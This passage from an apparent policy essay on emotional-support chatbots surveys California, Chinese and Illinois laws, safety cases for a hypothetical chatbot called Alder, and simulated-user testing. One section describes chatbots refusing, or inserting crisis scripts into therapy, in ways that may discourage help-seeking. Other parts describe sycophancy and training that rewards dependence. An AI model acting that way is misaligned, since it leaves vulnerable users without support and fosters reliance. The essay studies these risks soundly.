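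That last reply works better in theory than in practice. A family with a disturbing transcript can find a lawyer, but someone who was given a phone number instead of a conversation will struggle to prove that this harmed them. Liability therefore probably does push makers to have their chatbots say less, as Miers and Yeh fear.

Companies' actions so far give some support to both sides. OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and has since added parental controls without ending emotional conversations. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while it faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators. Nobody has good evidence about how those conversations affected teenagers, so it is unclear whether ending them protected teenagers or deprived them of support. A broad shield from liability would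 make such evidence harder to get, because fewer cases would reach the stage at which a court can order a company to hand over its records.

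## Chatbot laws that require precautions or proof in advance

Legislatures have begun to write rules specifically for chatbots, without waiting for the courts or conclusive research. American state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Such laws can be strict without requiring a company to prove that its chatbot is safe.

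### Five kinds of requirement

| Requirement | Typical rule | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and crisis protocols | Tell users that they are talking to a machine, and refer suicidal users to a crisis line | That it gives the notices and referrals |
| Design limits | Turn off long-term memory for children, or limit their daily use | That the limits are in place |
| Bans for minors | Do not offer children a virtual partner | That it keeps children out |
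| Duty of care | Take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm | Usually nothing, until someone offers evidence that it was careless |
| Safety assessment before launch | Examine the risks and record the results | That it did the assessment or, under a stricter law, that the chatbot is safe |

A legislature that adopts any of the first four measures before anyone has proved harm is taking a precaution. But the law already specifies the precaution, so the company has to prove at most that it complied. The maker of Fern, the invented companion app, could turn off memory for children, cap their daily use and keep selling the app even if its research is inconclusive. A ban for minors is stricter, but the maker still has nothing to prove, because even excellent evidence would not lift the ban. Only a safety assessment can put the burden of proof on the maker before launch, and whether it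 does depends on what the assessment must contain and who must accept it.

### China's assessment before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on July 15, 2026. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the measures cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude services without this interaction, such as customer service, factual question answering, work assistants and educational tools.

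The measures would clearly cover Fern. They probably wouldn't cover a chatbot sold for email and homework, even if some of its users had come to confide in it every night. Its maker would have to file an assessment if it added a companion feature, but a change in how people use the product doesn't count as adding one.

Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind, and all minors must use a special mode with time limits. For users of any age, companies may not induce emotional dependence or damage real relationships, and they must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if they detect an intention to self-harm. A man like the lonely widower could keep his evening conversations, but his provider would have to show him risk warnings and advice on healthy use.

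A company must file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator before launch, after a significant technical change, and on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins list what it must cover:

- safety measures and the handling of training data
- how the company identifies users in extreme situations and responds to emergencies
- the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service
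- protections for minors and elderly people
- how the company handles complaints and fixes major safety problems

The company has to report how long people talk to its chatbot, but none of the required items measures whether users become lonelier, more dependent or more unwell.

The law firm describes no requirement that officials find a chatbot safe before it goes on sale. Provincial officials review the reports in writing once a year, and app stores must check that a company has completed its assessment and filing before they list its app. In this respect the measures resemble the EU's registration of chemicals.

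The user thresholds are still useful. At launch, Fern's maker would know only how long its 200 volunteers had used the app. By the time it had 100,000 monthly users, it could report how many talked to Fern for five hours a day. Officials could then ask for a study of those users, although the measures do not appear to require one.

The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to twice that if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. An order to stop providing the service is a much greater threat to a large company.

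### SB 243 and the bill Newsom vetoed

California began with disclosure and crisis protocols in SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, summarizes SB 243's main duties. Companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

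SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, internal business tools and some others. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it can cover a general-purpose chatbot whose maker never offered companionship. This approach is broader than China's and very different from that of medical-device law, which depends on intended use.

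On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained that the bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was not foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. This conduct included encouraging self-harm or violence and having sexually explicit conversations with a child. Legislators had already narrowed the bill in response to opposition, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), but Newsom still thought it so broad that it might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots.

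Newsom had a point, because testers cannot try every conversation. If a company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no harmful response, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 per million conversations. A court might accept that result, since the bill covered only foreseeable behavior, but a cautious company might have preferred to exclude children altogether. A legislature that wants proof of safety has to decide what failure rate it will accept.

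### Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety. One of them, AB 1709, requires social media companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Another allows penalties of up to $1 million per child against large social media companies that negligently harm children (ABC News, 2026, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks*).

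The main chatbot law in the package is SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. The company supported the bill. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

From July 1, 2027, SB 1119 requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and to take reasonable measures against any risk it identifies (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The assessment must summarize "any evaluation" of each type of harm the law covers and describe the company's methods. If the company used only public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), it must justify running no other tests. No official has to approve the assessment, so the company judges for itself whether its evidence is good enough, much as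 under the EU's general product safety rules.

The law covers psychological harm only if it is severe, reasonably foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". A company might argue that its chatbot caused no such harm if the only children it made worse were already ill. But courts in injury cases usually hold defendants responsible even when a prior illness made the victim more vulnerable, and children who are already ill may be most at risk.

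SB 1119 also requires that, by default, companies switch off long-term memory and push notifications for children and limit their use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. A company that does not determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so it could also cut off an adult after an hour unless it knows he is an adult.

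As an exception, a company can give 16- and 17-year-olds memory by default if it has effective controls, such as ones that stop the chatbot from returning to a risky topic from an earlier conversation. Memory with such controls is close to the safer version of Fern's memory that a jury might consider under *Barker*. The exception is one of the few places where the law makes a feature depend on whether a safeguard works.

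Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, praising a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick connection to a crisis line. The text allows either response at that stage, although news reports described the alert to parents as compulsory. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would give families who later sue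 some of the evidence they need.

Independent audits begin later. Companies with a chatbot already on sale must complete their first audit by January 1, 2029, and repeat it every two years. Auditors check whether a company has followed the law and how it tested its safeguards. The public sees only a high-level summary, and the state's attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Fern's maker would almost certainly qualify for this exemption, and so would the makers of many specialist companion apps, even though companion chatbots handled adolescent emergencies much worse than general-purpose ones in the test JCOTS described.

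Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only over the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, notices and harmful replies, so they cannot sue a company for skipping its risk assessment. They must also prove in court that the violation caused actual harm, which remains difficult, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

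For the first half of 2027, companies seem to have no duty under either law to remind children to take breaks. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's separate protections for minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so it would normally take effect on January 1, 2027, as new California laws do. The replacement duties do not start until July 1.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California on AI therapy. In August 2025 it prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative and similar support. California's rule for children exempts FDA-regulated devices, but the Illinois law has no exemption for products that have done well in trials. Even if the makers of Therabot repeated their trial with ten times as many people, they still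 could not offer it to the public in Illinois as an independent therapist. A companion chatbot that doesn't claim to provide therapy faces less legal risk under the Illinois law, even if the evidence that it is safe is weak.

No federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children or to guard against it, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), published on November 30 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Congress is considering several proposals. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relies more on parental controls. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which covers safety, privacy and the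 role of parents, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

The House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety bills by a large majority on June 29, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the package's future was unclear because it differed from the Senate's versions. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

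### A duty of care or targeted safeguards

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care toward minors. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms when designing and running their chatbots. They would also have to test the chatbots for safety with minors and publish the results. If a child came to harm, a court could then compare what the company did with what it should have done.

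The group mainly argues that companies can drop voluntary commitments that become inconvenient. It says large AI companies have kept only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites leaked documents describing how Meta was training chatbots to message users first to bring them back. Bernstein's argument for common rules applies to features like this one.

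In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in a crisis to a hotline or professional. A company could find this kind of failure before launch without a year-long study. It could run test conversations, count the missed referrals and publish the rate.

The case is weaker for slow harms such as emotional reliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the risks well documented, but lawsuits and investigations mostly document individual cases and particular responses, not how common the harm is. The group also notes that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI. That figure covers every kind of AI, so it is a poor guide to how many confide in a chatbot.

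The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, instead favors narrower safeguards against documented harms. Its paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes letting parents mark a device as a child's and requiring apps and websites with age-restricted content to check for that mark. It also recommends that legislators encourage parental controls, address conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts, set standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, and fund more research. Ambrose opposes age checks for everyone, bans for all minors, and legal limits on usage time. She argues that legislators are copying ineffective social media rules, and that vague definitions of harm and talk of addiction lead to restrictions that cut children off from useful tools.

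Ambrose's point about time limits is well supported. No trial shows that harm begins at two hours a day, and nobody in OpenAI and MIT's four-week study averaged even half an hour a day. California's limit may still be a reasonable precaution, since OpenAI's figures on average use suggest that few teenagers would reach it. But those few might include teenagers with no one else to talk to.

Her advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is harder to defend. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy and judgment tested adults in single conversations, so they do not prove lasting harm to children. The experiments are still better evidence than legislators have for most of the harms they want to address.

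ITIF and Americans for Responsible Innovation could agree on a rule about crisis responses, but they differ over what to do about a harm that is plausible but undocumented. If Fern gradually leads teenagers to see less of their friends, ITIF's approach would leave it alone until researchers document the problem, and rely on parents and public funding in the meantime. A duty of care would require Fern's maker to act as soon as the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The maker could still launch Fern with inconclusive evidence, and an injured teenager would normally have to prove that the maker had been careless. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would move much of the burden of production to companies, but it stops well short of strong precaution.

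### Lobbying over definitions

Most of these duties apply only to products that meet the definition of a companion chatbot. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are pushing for wording that would exclude some of their main products.

The California Broadband & Video Association asked legislators to replace California's broad definition with New York's, according to an analysis of another bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general-purpose chatbot that waits for its user to bring up a breakup could fall outside that definition. Most emotional use seems to happen with general-purpose chatbots,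 so the change could leave most of the people concerned without protection. But under a broad definition, a limit meant for companionship may interrupt a student who is using the same chatbot to revise for an exam.

Companies have also tried to narrow the harms that count. In an April 2026 letter, an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) objected to the definition of harm in SB 1119 and complained that a children's safety bill seemed to create duties toward adults. The draft at the time covered psychological harm that was severe "or" reasonably foreseeable, but the enacted law covers only harm that is severe "and" reasonably foreseeable, and most of its duties now refer to "child users". If Fern's maker could foresee that thousands of teenagers would become mildly dependent on it, the law would not cover that harm, although the draft would have. Many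 groups negotiated over the bill, so the letter may not have caused these changes.

### The evidence companies do not have to supply

None of these laws requires a company to show that emotional use of its chatbot doesn't leave people worse off. Medical-device law can require evidence about patients' health, but only for chatbots that count as medical devices.

SB 243 requires companies to report each year, starting on July 1, 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The California Legislature also required them to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but companies don't have to track those users over time or compare them with anyone else for these reports. If Fern's referrals doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the cause could be more users, more distress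 or a better detector.

SB 1119 requires companies to document how they evaluated harms and tested safeguards, but a company could do the evaluation and testing by running scripted conversations. The law specifically requires only one study with real people, which tests whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. That study is due by 2028 and then every two years. China's measures call for data on how many people use a service and for how long, but not for evidence of how those people are doing.

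The June 2026 draft of California's SB 1119 would have required risk assessments to consider the likelihood of harm and "empirical data from actual use", and would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed these provisions before the final vote. Even with them, the bill would not have required companies to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot, so a company could have supplied all the data without showing whether its lonely users had been just as lonely before they started using it.

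## What a safety case for emotional use would have to claim

To show that emotional use of its chatbot does not leave people worse off, a company would need both test results and an explanation of why those results were enough. Engineers call this a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. The maker therefore has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

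### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown their systems were safe by following design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining the dangers of its own system. In July 1988, 167 people died in a disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. The official inquiry's first recommendation, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations of 1992 put this into effect, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations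 1992* (1995) by HSE, Britain's safety regulator.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that new British defence, nuclear and rail systems also need a safety case before approval. Aviation companies use safety cases too. Hospitals have more often counted errors and injuries. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) warns that such counts can give a false sense of safety if nobody knows whether a good record is due to design or luck. A chatbot maker that knows of no serious injuries can be misled in the same way. But safety cases can also give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

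Researchers adapted the idea to advanced AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: it is incapable of causing one, outside controls would prevent one, it reliably behaves as intended, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each type of risk and that developers prove their systems stay below it. Buhl and colleagues then set out what a safety case for a general-purpose AI system should contain.

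Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a research program on them. This work is mostly about catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons attacks. Feakins and colleagues point out that some definitions leave out the psychological harm that sycophancy could cause. They also criticize developers for basing safety cases on tests of the finished system, when a safety case should begin with the design. Engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence that it is safe.

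A company could make a safety case for emotional use. Clymer and colleagues limit their own definition of the term to catastrophes but accept that it can cover other harms.

### Claims, arguments, evidence, context and defeaters

Alder is a hypothetical general-purpose chatbot for adults, with 10 million weekly users. Its maker has never advertised it as a source of comfort, but many people use it that way.

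A safety case for Alder would consist of claims, evidence, arguments and context. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "Alder responds well to users in crisis". Evidence is something people have observed, such as the results of 3,000 test conversations. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The context is the conditions in which the case holds, including the version of Alder, its safeguards and who may use it.

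A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as logs in which Alder ignored users in crisis. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as test conversations graded by people with no clinical training. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning from evidence to claim. For example, Alder might have legitimately passed every test, but the tests used scripted users who expressed their distress more clearly than real people do.

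*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim, and every claim that rests on it, as unsupported until the maker refutes each defeater or openly accepts it as a remaining doubt. Missing evidence therefore counts against the maker. However, a maker could accept too many doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for dismissing each defeater so that reviewers can check them.

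Evidence can also be consistent with a claim without supporting it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure they describe, where e is the evidence and c the claim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Suppose 90% of chatbots that are safe for emotional use would get high ratings from users, and so would 85% of harmful ones, because people like flattery. One measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim divides the difference between these rates by their sum, on a scale from 0 (no support) to 1 (maximum support). High ratings then score only 0.05 / 1.75, or about 0.03. If 80% of safe chatbots but only 10% of harmful ones would pass a long trial, passing it scores about 0.78. Such probabilities are usually guesses, so Bloomfield and Rushby generally recommend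 asking how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one, without calculating a number.

### The top claim for Alder

The maker could make the following claim:

*Among adults who use the current version of Alder emotionally for a year, with its safeguards on, the rate of severe distress is at most one percentage point higher than among similar adults given a version that helps only with practical tasks. The same limit holds separately for people with a history of psychosis, people who have recently been suicidal and people who live alone.*

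Severe distress is a placeholder here for a longer list of outcomes the maker would have to name, such as suicide attempts and loss of contact with friends. The comparator is the task-only version, and the margin is one percentage point. This comparator suits a regulator deciding whether to restrict emotional use, because Alder's users would have the task-only version after the restriction.

The maker could break the top claim into six smaller ones:

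1. Alder recognizes users in crisis and responds well.
2. It does not reinforce delusions, even over long conversations.
3. Emotional reliance and the displacement of other relationships stay below stated limits.
4. Alder identifies minors and treats them differently.
5. Neither Alder's training nor its maker's revenue rewards dependence.
6. The maker will notice harm after launch and stop it.

**Crises.** A percentage alone can make the crisis claim look stronger than it is. If 0.15% of Alder's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, that is 15,000 people. A chatbot that responds well to 98% of them still fails 300 a week. The maker also has to define a good response for each stage of a crisis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found no existing benchmark that tested how chatbots respond as a user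 moves from suicidal thoughts to planning.

The claim about delusions has to specify the length of conversation it covers. If Alder had an independent 1% chance of endorsing a user's false belief in each reply, it would do so at least once in 87% of conversations with 200 replies. Real chatbots may get worse as a conversation continues. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill et al., 2026) cites a test of 27 medical language models in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 during adversarial conversations. The claim should also cover people without a diagnosis. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that chatbots probably amplify beliefs in the general population too, though more subtly.

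**Reliance and displacement.** A limit on reliance is the hardest to define. When people rely on AI for factual decisions, researchers can count how often they accept a wrong answer, but there is no similar measure of too much comfort. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for signs that reliance had become compulsive, crowded out other support or weakened a person's own judgment. In 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, they found at least one such sign in 63.2%, but observable harm in only 10.5%.

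Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and build on each other, so Alder's maker could set a limit on the share of users who show such a pattern for several weeks. Counting every sign as a failure would lead it to restrict many people who show no harm, while counting only visible harm would make it act late and miss whatever users never mentioned. Displacement needs a separate limit, because a transcript seldom shows whether someone has stopped calling his brother. The donated conversations came from companion apps, so the maker can't use their rates to predict Alder's.

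**Minors.** Alder is meant for adults, but some children will use it. Suppose that 5% of accounts belong to minors, and that an age detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. For every million accounts, it would miss 5,000 minors and treat 47,500 adults as children. The maker would have to show that Alder is acceptably safe for the minors the detector misses, and that wrongly flagged adults can easily correct the error.

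**Training and revenue.** A claim about incentives is useful even if the other claims are true, because incentives affect what the next version will be like. They are also part of the design history that Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover. The maker might claim that it does not train Alder to prolong emotional conversations or bring users back to them, and that no manager's bonus depends on the length of those conversations. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of replies, which can increase sycophancy. A likely defeater is that such ratings reward dependence indirectly, because people give high marks to a chatbot that always takes their side.

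**Harm after launch.** Alder's maker could claim that it would detect a 20% rise in the rate of delusional conversations within a month, and could withdraw the responsible update within two days. A promise to monitor Alder is too vague to count as a claim. Buhl and colleagues recommend tracking measurements that would show whether each claim still holds.

The top claim could be false even if all six claims were true. For example, Alder might encourage people to leave good marriages without missing a crisis or fostering reliance. Bloomfield and Rushby would require a further claim, backed by evidence, that the list of dangers is complete. Clymer and colleagues would also have the maker check how parts of a system interact. Long-term memory and a tendency to agree might each be fairly harmless alone, but together they could lead Alder to bring up a user's suspicion every night and agree with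 it. A trial that tested the top claim directly would guard against dangers nobody had listed.

Conversely, Alder might improve most users' lives but respond dangerously to some people in crisis. A regulator has to decide in advance whether the benefits can make up for such a failure. For crises, they probably should not, because a safer response to one user need not reduce the benefits to others.

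### How the choices can rig the result

Suppose a million adults use Alder emotionally, and 50,000 of them have a history of psychosis. After a year, 30% of that group are severely distressed, compared with 20% of similar people who had the task-only version. Among the other 950,000, 5% are severely distressed, compared with 5.2% of similar people who had the task-only version.

Across all users, 6.25% are severely distressed with Alder and 5.94% with the task-only version. The difference is only 0.31 percentage points, so a claim about the average would be true. Yet Alder has left 5,000 more people with a history of psychosis severely distressed, and 1,900 fewer people without one. The separate limits in the top claim prevent the maker from hiding this harm in the average. Critics can misuse subgroups too. If they search 40 groups for harm and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in each,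 they should expect about two false alarms even if the chatbot is harmless. The maker and regulator should therefore name the vulnerable groups before anyone sees the results.

The choice of comparator can reverse the conclusion. Alder's 6.25% rate of severe distress looks like an improvement if the rate is 8% among people on a waiting list for therapy, but looks harmful if the rate is 4% among people who see a counselor every week. A counselor is the right comparator for a health service that is considering replacing its staff with Alder, but not for a person who has no counselor to see.

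Comparing Alder with a similar product is also risky, because nobody has shown that existing chatbots are safe for emotional use. Rail companies in Europe may justify a risk by comparison with an existing system, and makers of self-driving cars often aim to be at least as safe as a human driver, but people have long experience of human drivers. If the maker compared each new version of Alder with the last, five updates that each raised the rate of distress by 0.9 points would all pass, despite raising it by 4.5 points in total.

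The margin determines how much evidence the maker needs. The university's study of Fern, the invented companion app, was consistent with a range from about two fewer cases of severe distress per hundred users to about four more, so Fern would fail with a margin of one percentage point and pass with a margin of five. If 4% of people would be severely distressed with or without the chatbot, a trial would need about 6,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting the one-point margin, but only about 240 to meet the five-point margin. A company that sets its own margin will be tempted to choose the wider one because the trial is cheaper. But among a million users, a five-point margin could allow 50,000 extra cases, and even a one-point margin could allow 10,000.

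For this reason the regulator should set the margin, as Wasil and colleagues propose for catastrophic risks. The maker could still have duties after meeting it. British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under that rule, if Alder's maker could prevent half of the remaining harm with a cheap change to Alder's memory, it would have to make the change even if Alder was already within the margin.

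Suhas and colleagues point out that the analysis of 18 therapy chatbot trials found the greatest benefit at about eight weeks, but no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. Emotional reliance may take longer than eight weeks to develop. A maker that stopped measuring at week eight could therefore report the benefit at its peak and little of the harm.

Finally, the maker could exclude emotional use from the case by stating that Alder is intended only for practical tasks. The case would then not cover the people most at risk. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes general-purpose chatbots as having effectively become mental health resources worldwide, so Alder's maker could hardly call such use unforeseeable. Buhl and colleagues allow a developer to exclude some uses but note that it may have to show how it will prevent them. If that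 requirement applied to Alder, its maker would have to either enforce the exclusion or include emotional use in the case. Enforcing it would mean interrupting people who had begun to confide in Alder, which carries its own risks.

### When safeguards cause harm

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, share Miers and Yeh's concern about chatbots that answer distress with a hotline number or a refusal. They argue that a sudden refusal can discourage people from seeking help again, drawing mainly on counseling theories and users' accounts, including an anonymous social media post. They have no data on how often this happens, but the risk is plausible enough for Alder's maker to list it as a defeater.

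Ni and Yang propose a gradual alternative. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. If one arose, it would acknowledge the person's distress, explain in plain language which rule applied and offer at least two safe options, such as help writing a message to a friend. But nobody has tested whether this works better than a refusal, and some of their sample lines could encourage reliance, such as one telling the user that they and the chatbot can continue their progress together when the user comes back.

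Safeguards can also interfere with therapy. Suhas and colleagues tested four language models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory, guided by a therapist. The models almost always acknowledged the patient's feelings, scoring 0.91 to 1.00 out of 1. In the most severe scenarios, however, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 on whether their replies were therapeutically appropriate. They calmed patients who were supposed to stay with the memory, offered false reassurance and inserted crisis information into controlled exercises. In a separate test of exercises that teach people to question distorted thoughts, one model's completion rate fell from 92% to 71% as the scenarios became more severe.

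Other language models graded these replies and no patients took part, so the tests don't show that anyone got worse, but they illustrate why a safety case has to specify its context. A crisis message may disrupt an exercise that a therapist is supervising but could be the right response to someone alone at night. A test that only counts crisis messages would reward the chatbot in both situations.

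Withdrawing a chatbot can also hurt people. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which some users of the companion app Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after it shut down. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analyzes 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction, and describes a similar reaction to a change in a platform. People on such forums are not typical users, but their posts can help a maker decide which harms to look for.

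Alder's maker should therefore support two claims about each safeguard: that it reduces the harm it targets, and that it does not cause too much other harm. For a crisis response, the maker would have to find out whether people reached help, since counting refusals would not show this. To support its promise to stop harm after launch, the maker would need a plan for users who depend on a feature it removes.

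### Companion chatbots and therapy products

Fern's maker could not exclude emotional use from its safety case, because it sells Fern for that purpose. It also has no task-only version to compare Fern with. A better comparison group would be similar people who were not offered Fern, although some of them would probably confide in a general-purpose chatbot instead.

The claims about reliance and revenue would be much harder to support. Fern sends a message every morning to bring people back, and its maker may earn the most from its most attached users. The maker could still argue that attachment is harmless if users still see their friends and can go a week without Fern. The maker would also need a claim about what happens to users if Fern shuts down, since a small company may fail and leave them in the same position as Soulmate's users.

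If Fern runs on another company's language model, Fern's maker may know little about how that model was trained. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that developers of the most advanced models do not currently give their customers safety cases for those models. Fern's maker would have to obtain the training information by contract or leave its claim about training unsupported.

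The maker of a therapy product can limit its safety case to a context where only adults with one condition use the product, people at high risk are excluded and a clinician supervises. But it must show that patients do better than they would with the care they would otherwise receive. Showing that they end up no worse off is not enough, because a treatment that does nothing could meet that standard and still keep people from one that works. Patient satisfaction is not enough either, and Suhas and colleagues cite a depression chatbot with 79% user satisfaction and no clinical validation.

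The maker of a therapy product would also have to claim that the product follows the treatment it advertises, even when the underlying model's general safeguards interfere. Reliance also has a different meaning here, because a patient may need to depend on a treatment for a while. The maker could set a fixed number of sessions and claim that patients keep their gains for at least six months after the last one.

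## What evidence could support those claims

The maker of Alder, the hypothetical general-purpose chatbot, could test it in simulated conversations, monitor its real ones, or follow people over time in trials and cohort studies. Simulations are quick and put nobody at risk, but they show only how Alder replies to invented people, while monitoring shows how it replies to real ones. To find out whether real users end up better or worse off, the maker has to compare them over time with similar people who did not confide in Alder.

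### Simulated users and AI judges

Many tests of this kind use three language models. One plays a person in distress, following a profile that sets the person's age, circumstances and suicide risk, and the chatbot being tested replies. A third model, called the judge, then grades the transcript using rules that clinicians wrote.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. It has 100 user profiles, of which 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. The recommended test runs two conversations per profile, each with up to 30 turns. The judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive and kept within the limits of an AI. It rates the chatbot on each of these five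 points as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful. The maker can see which question led to a bad rating and therefore what to fix. A full test of one chatbot costs about $220, so Alder's maker could afford to repeat it for every update.

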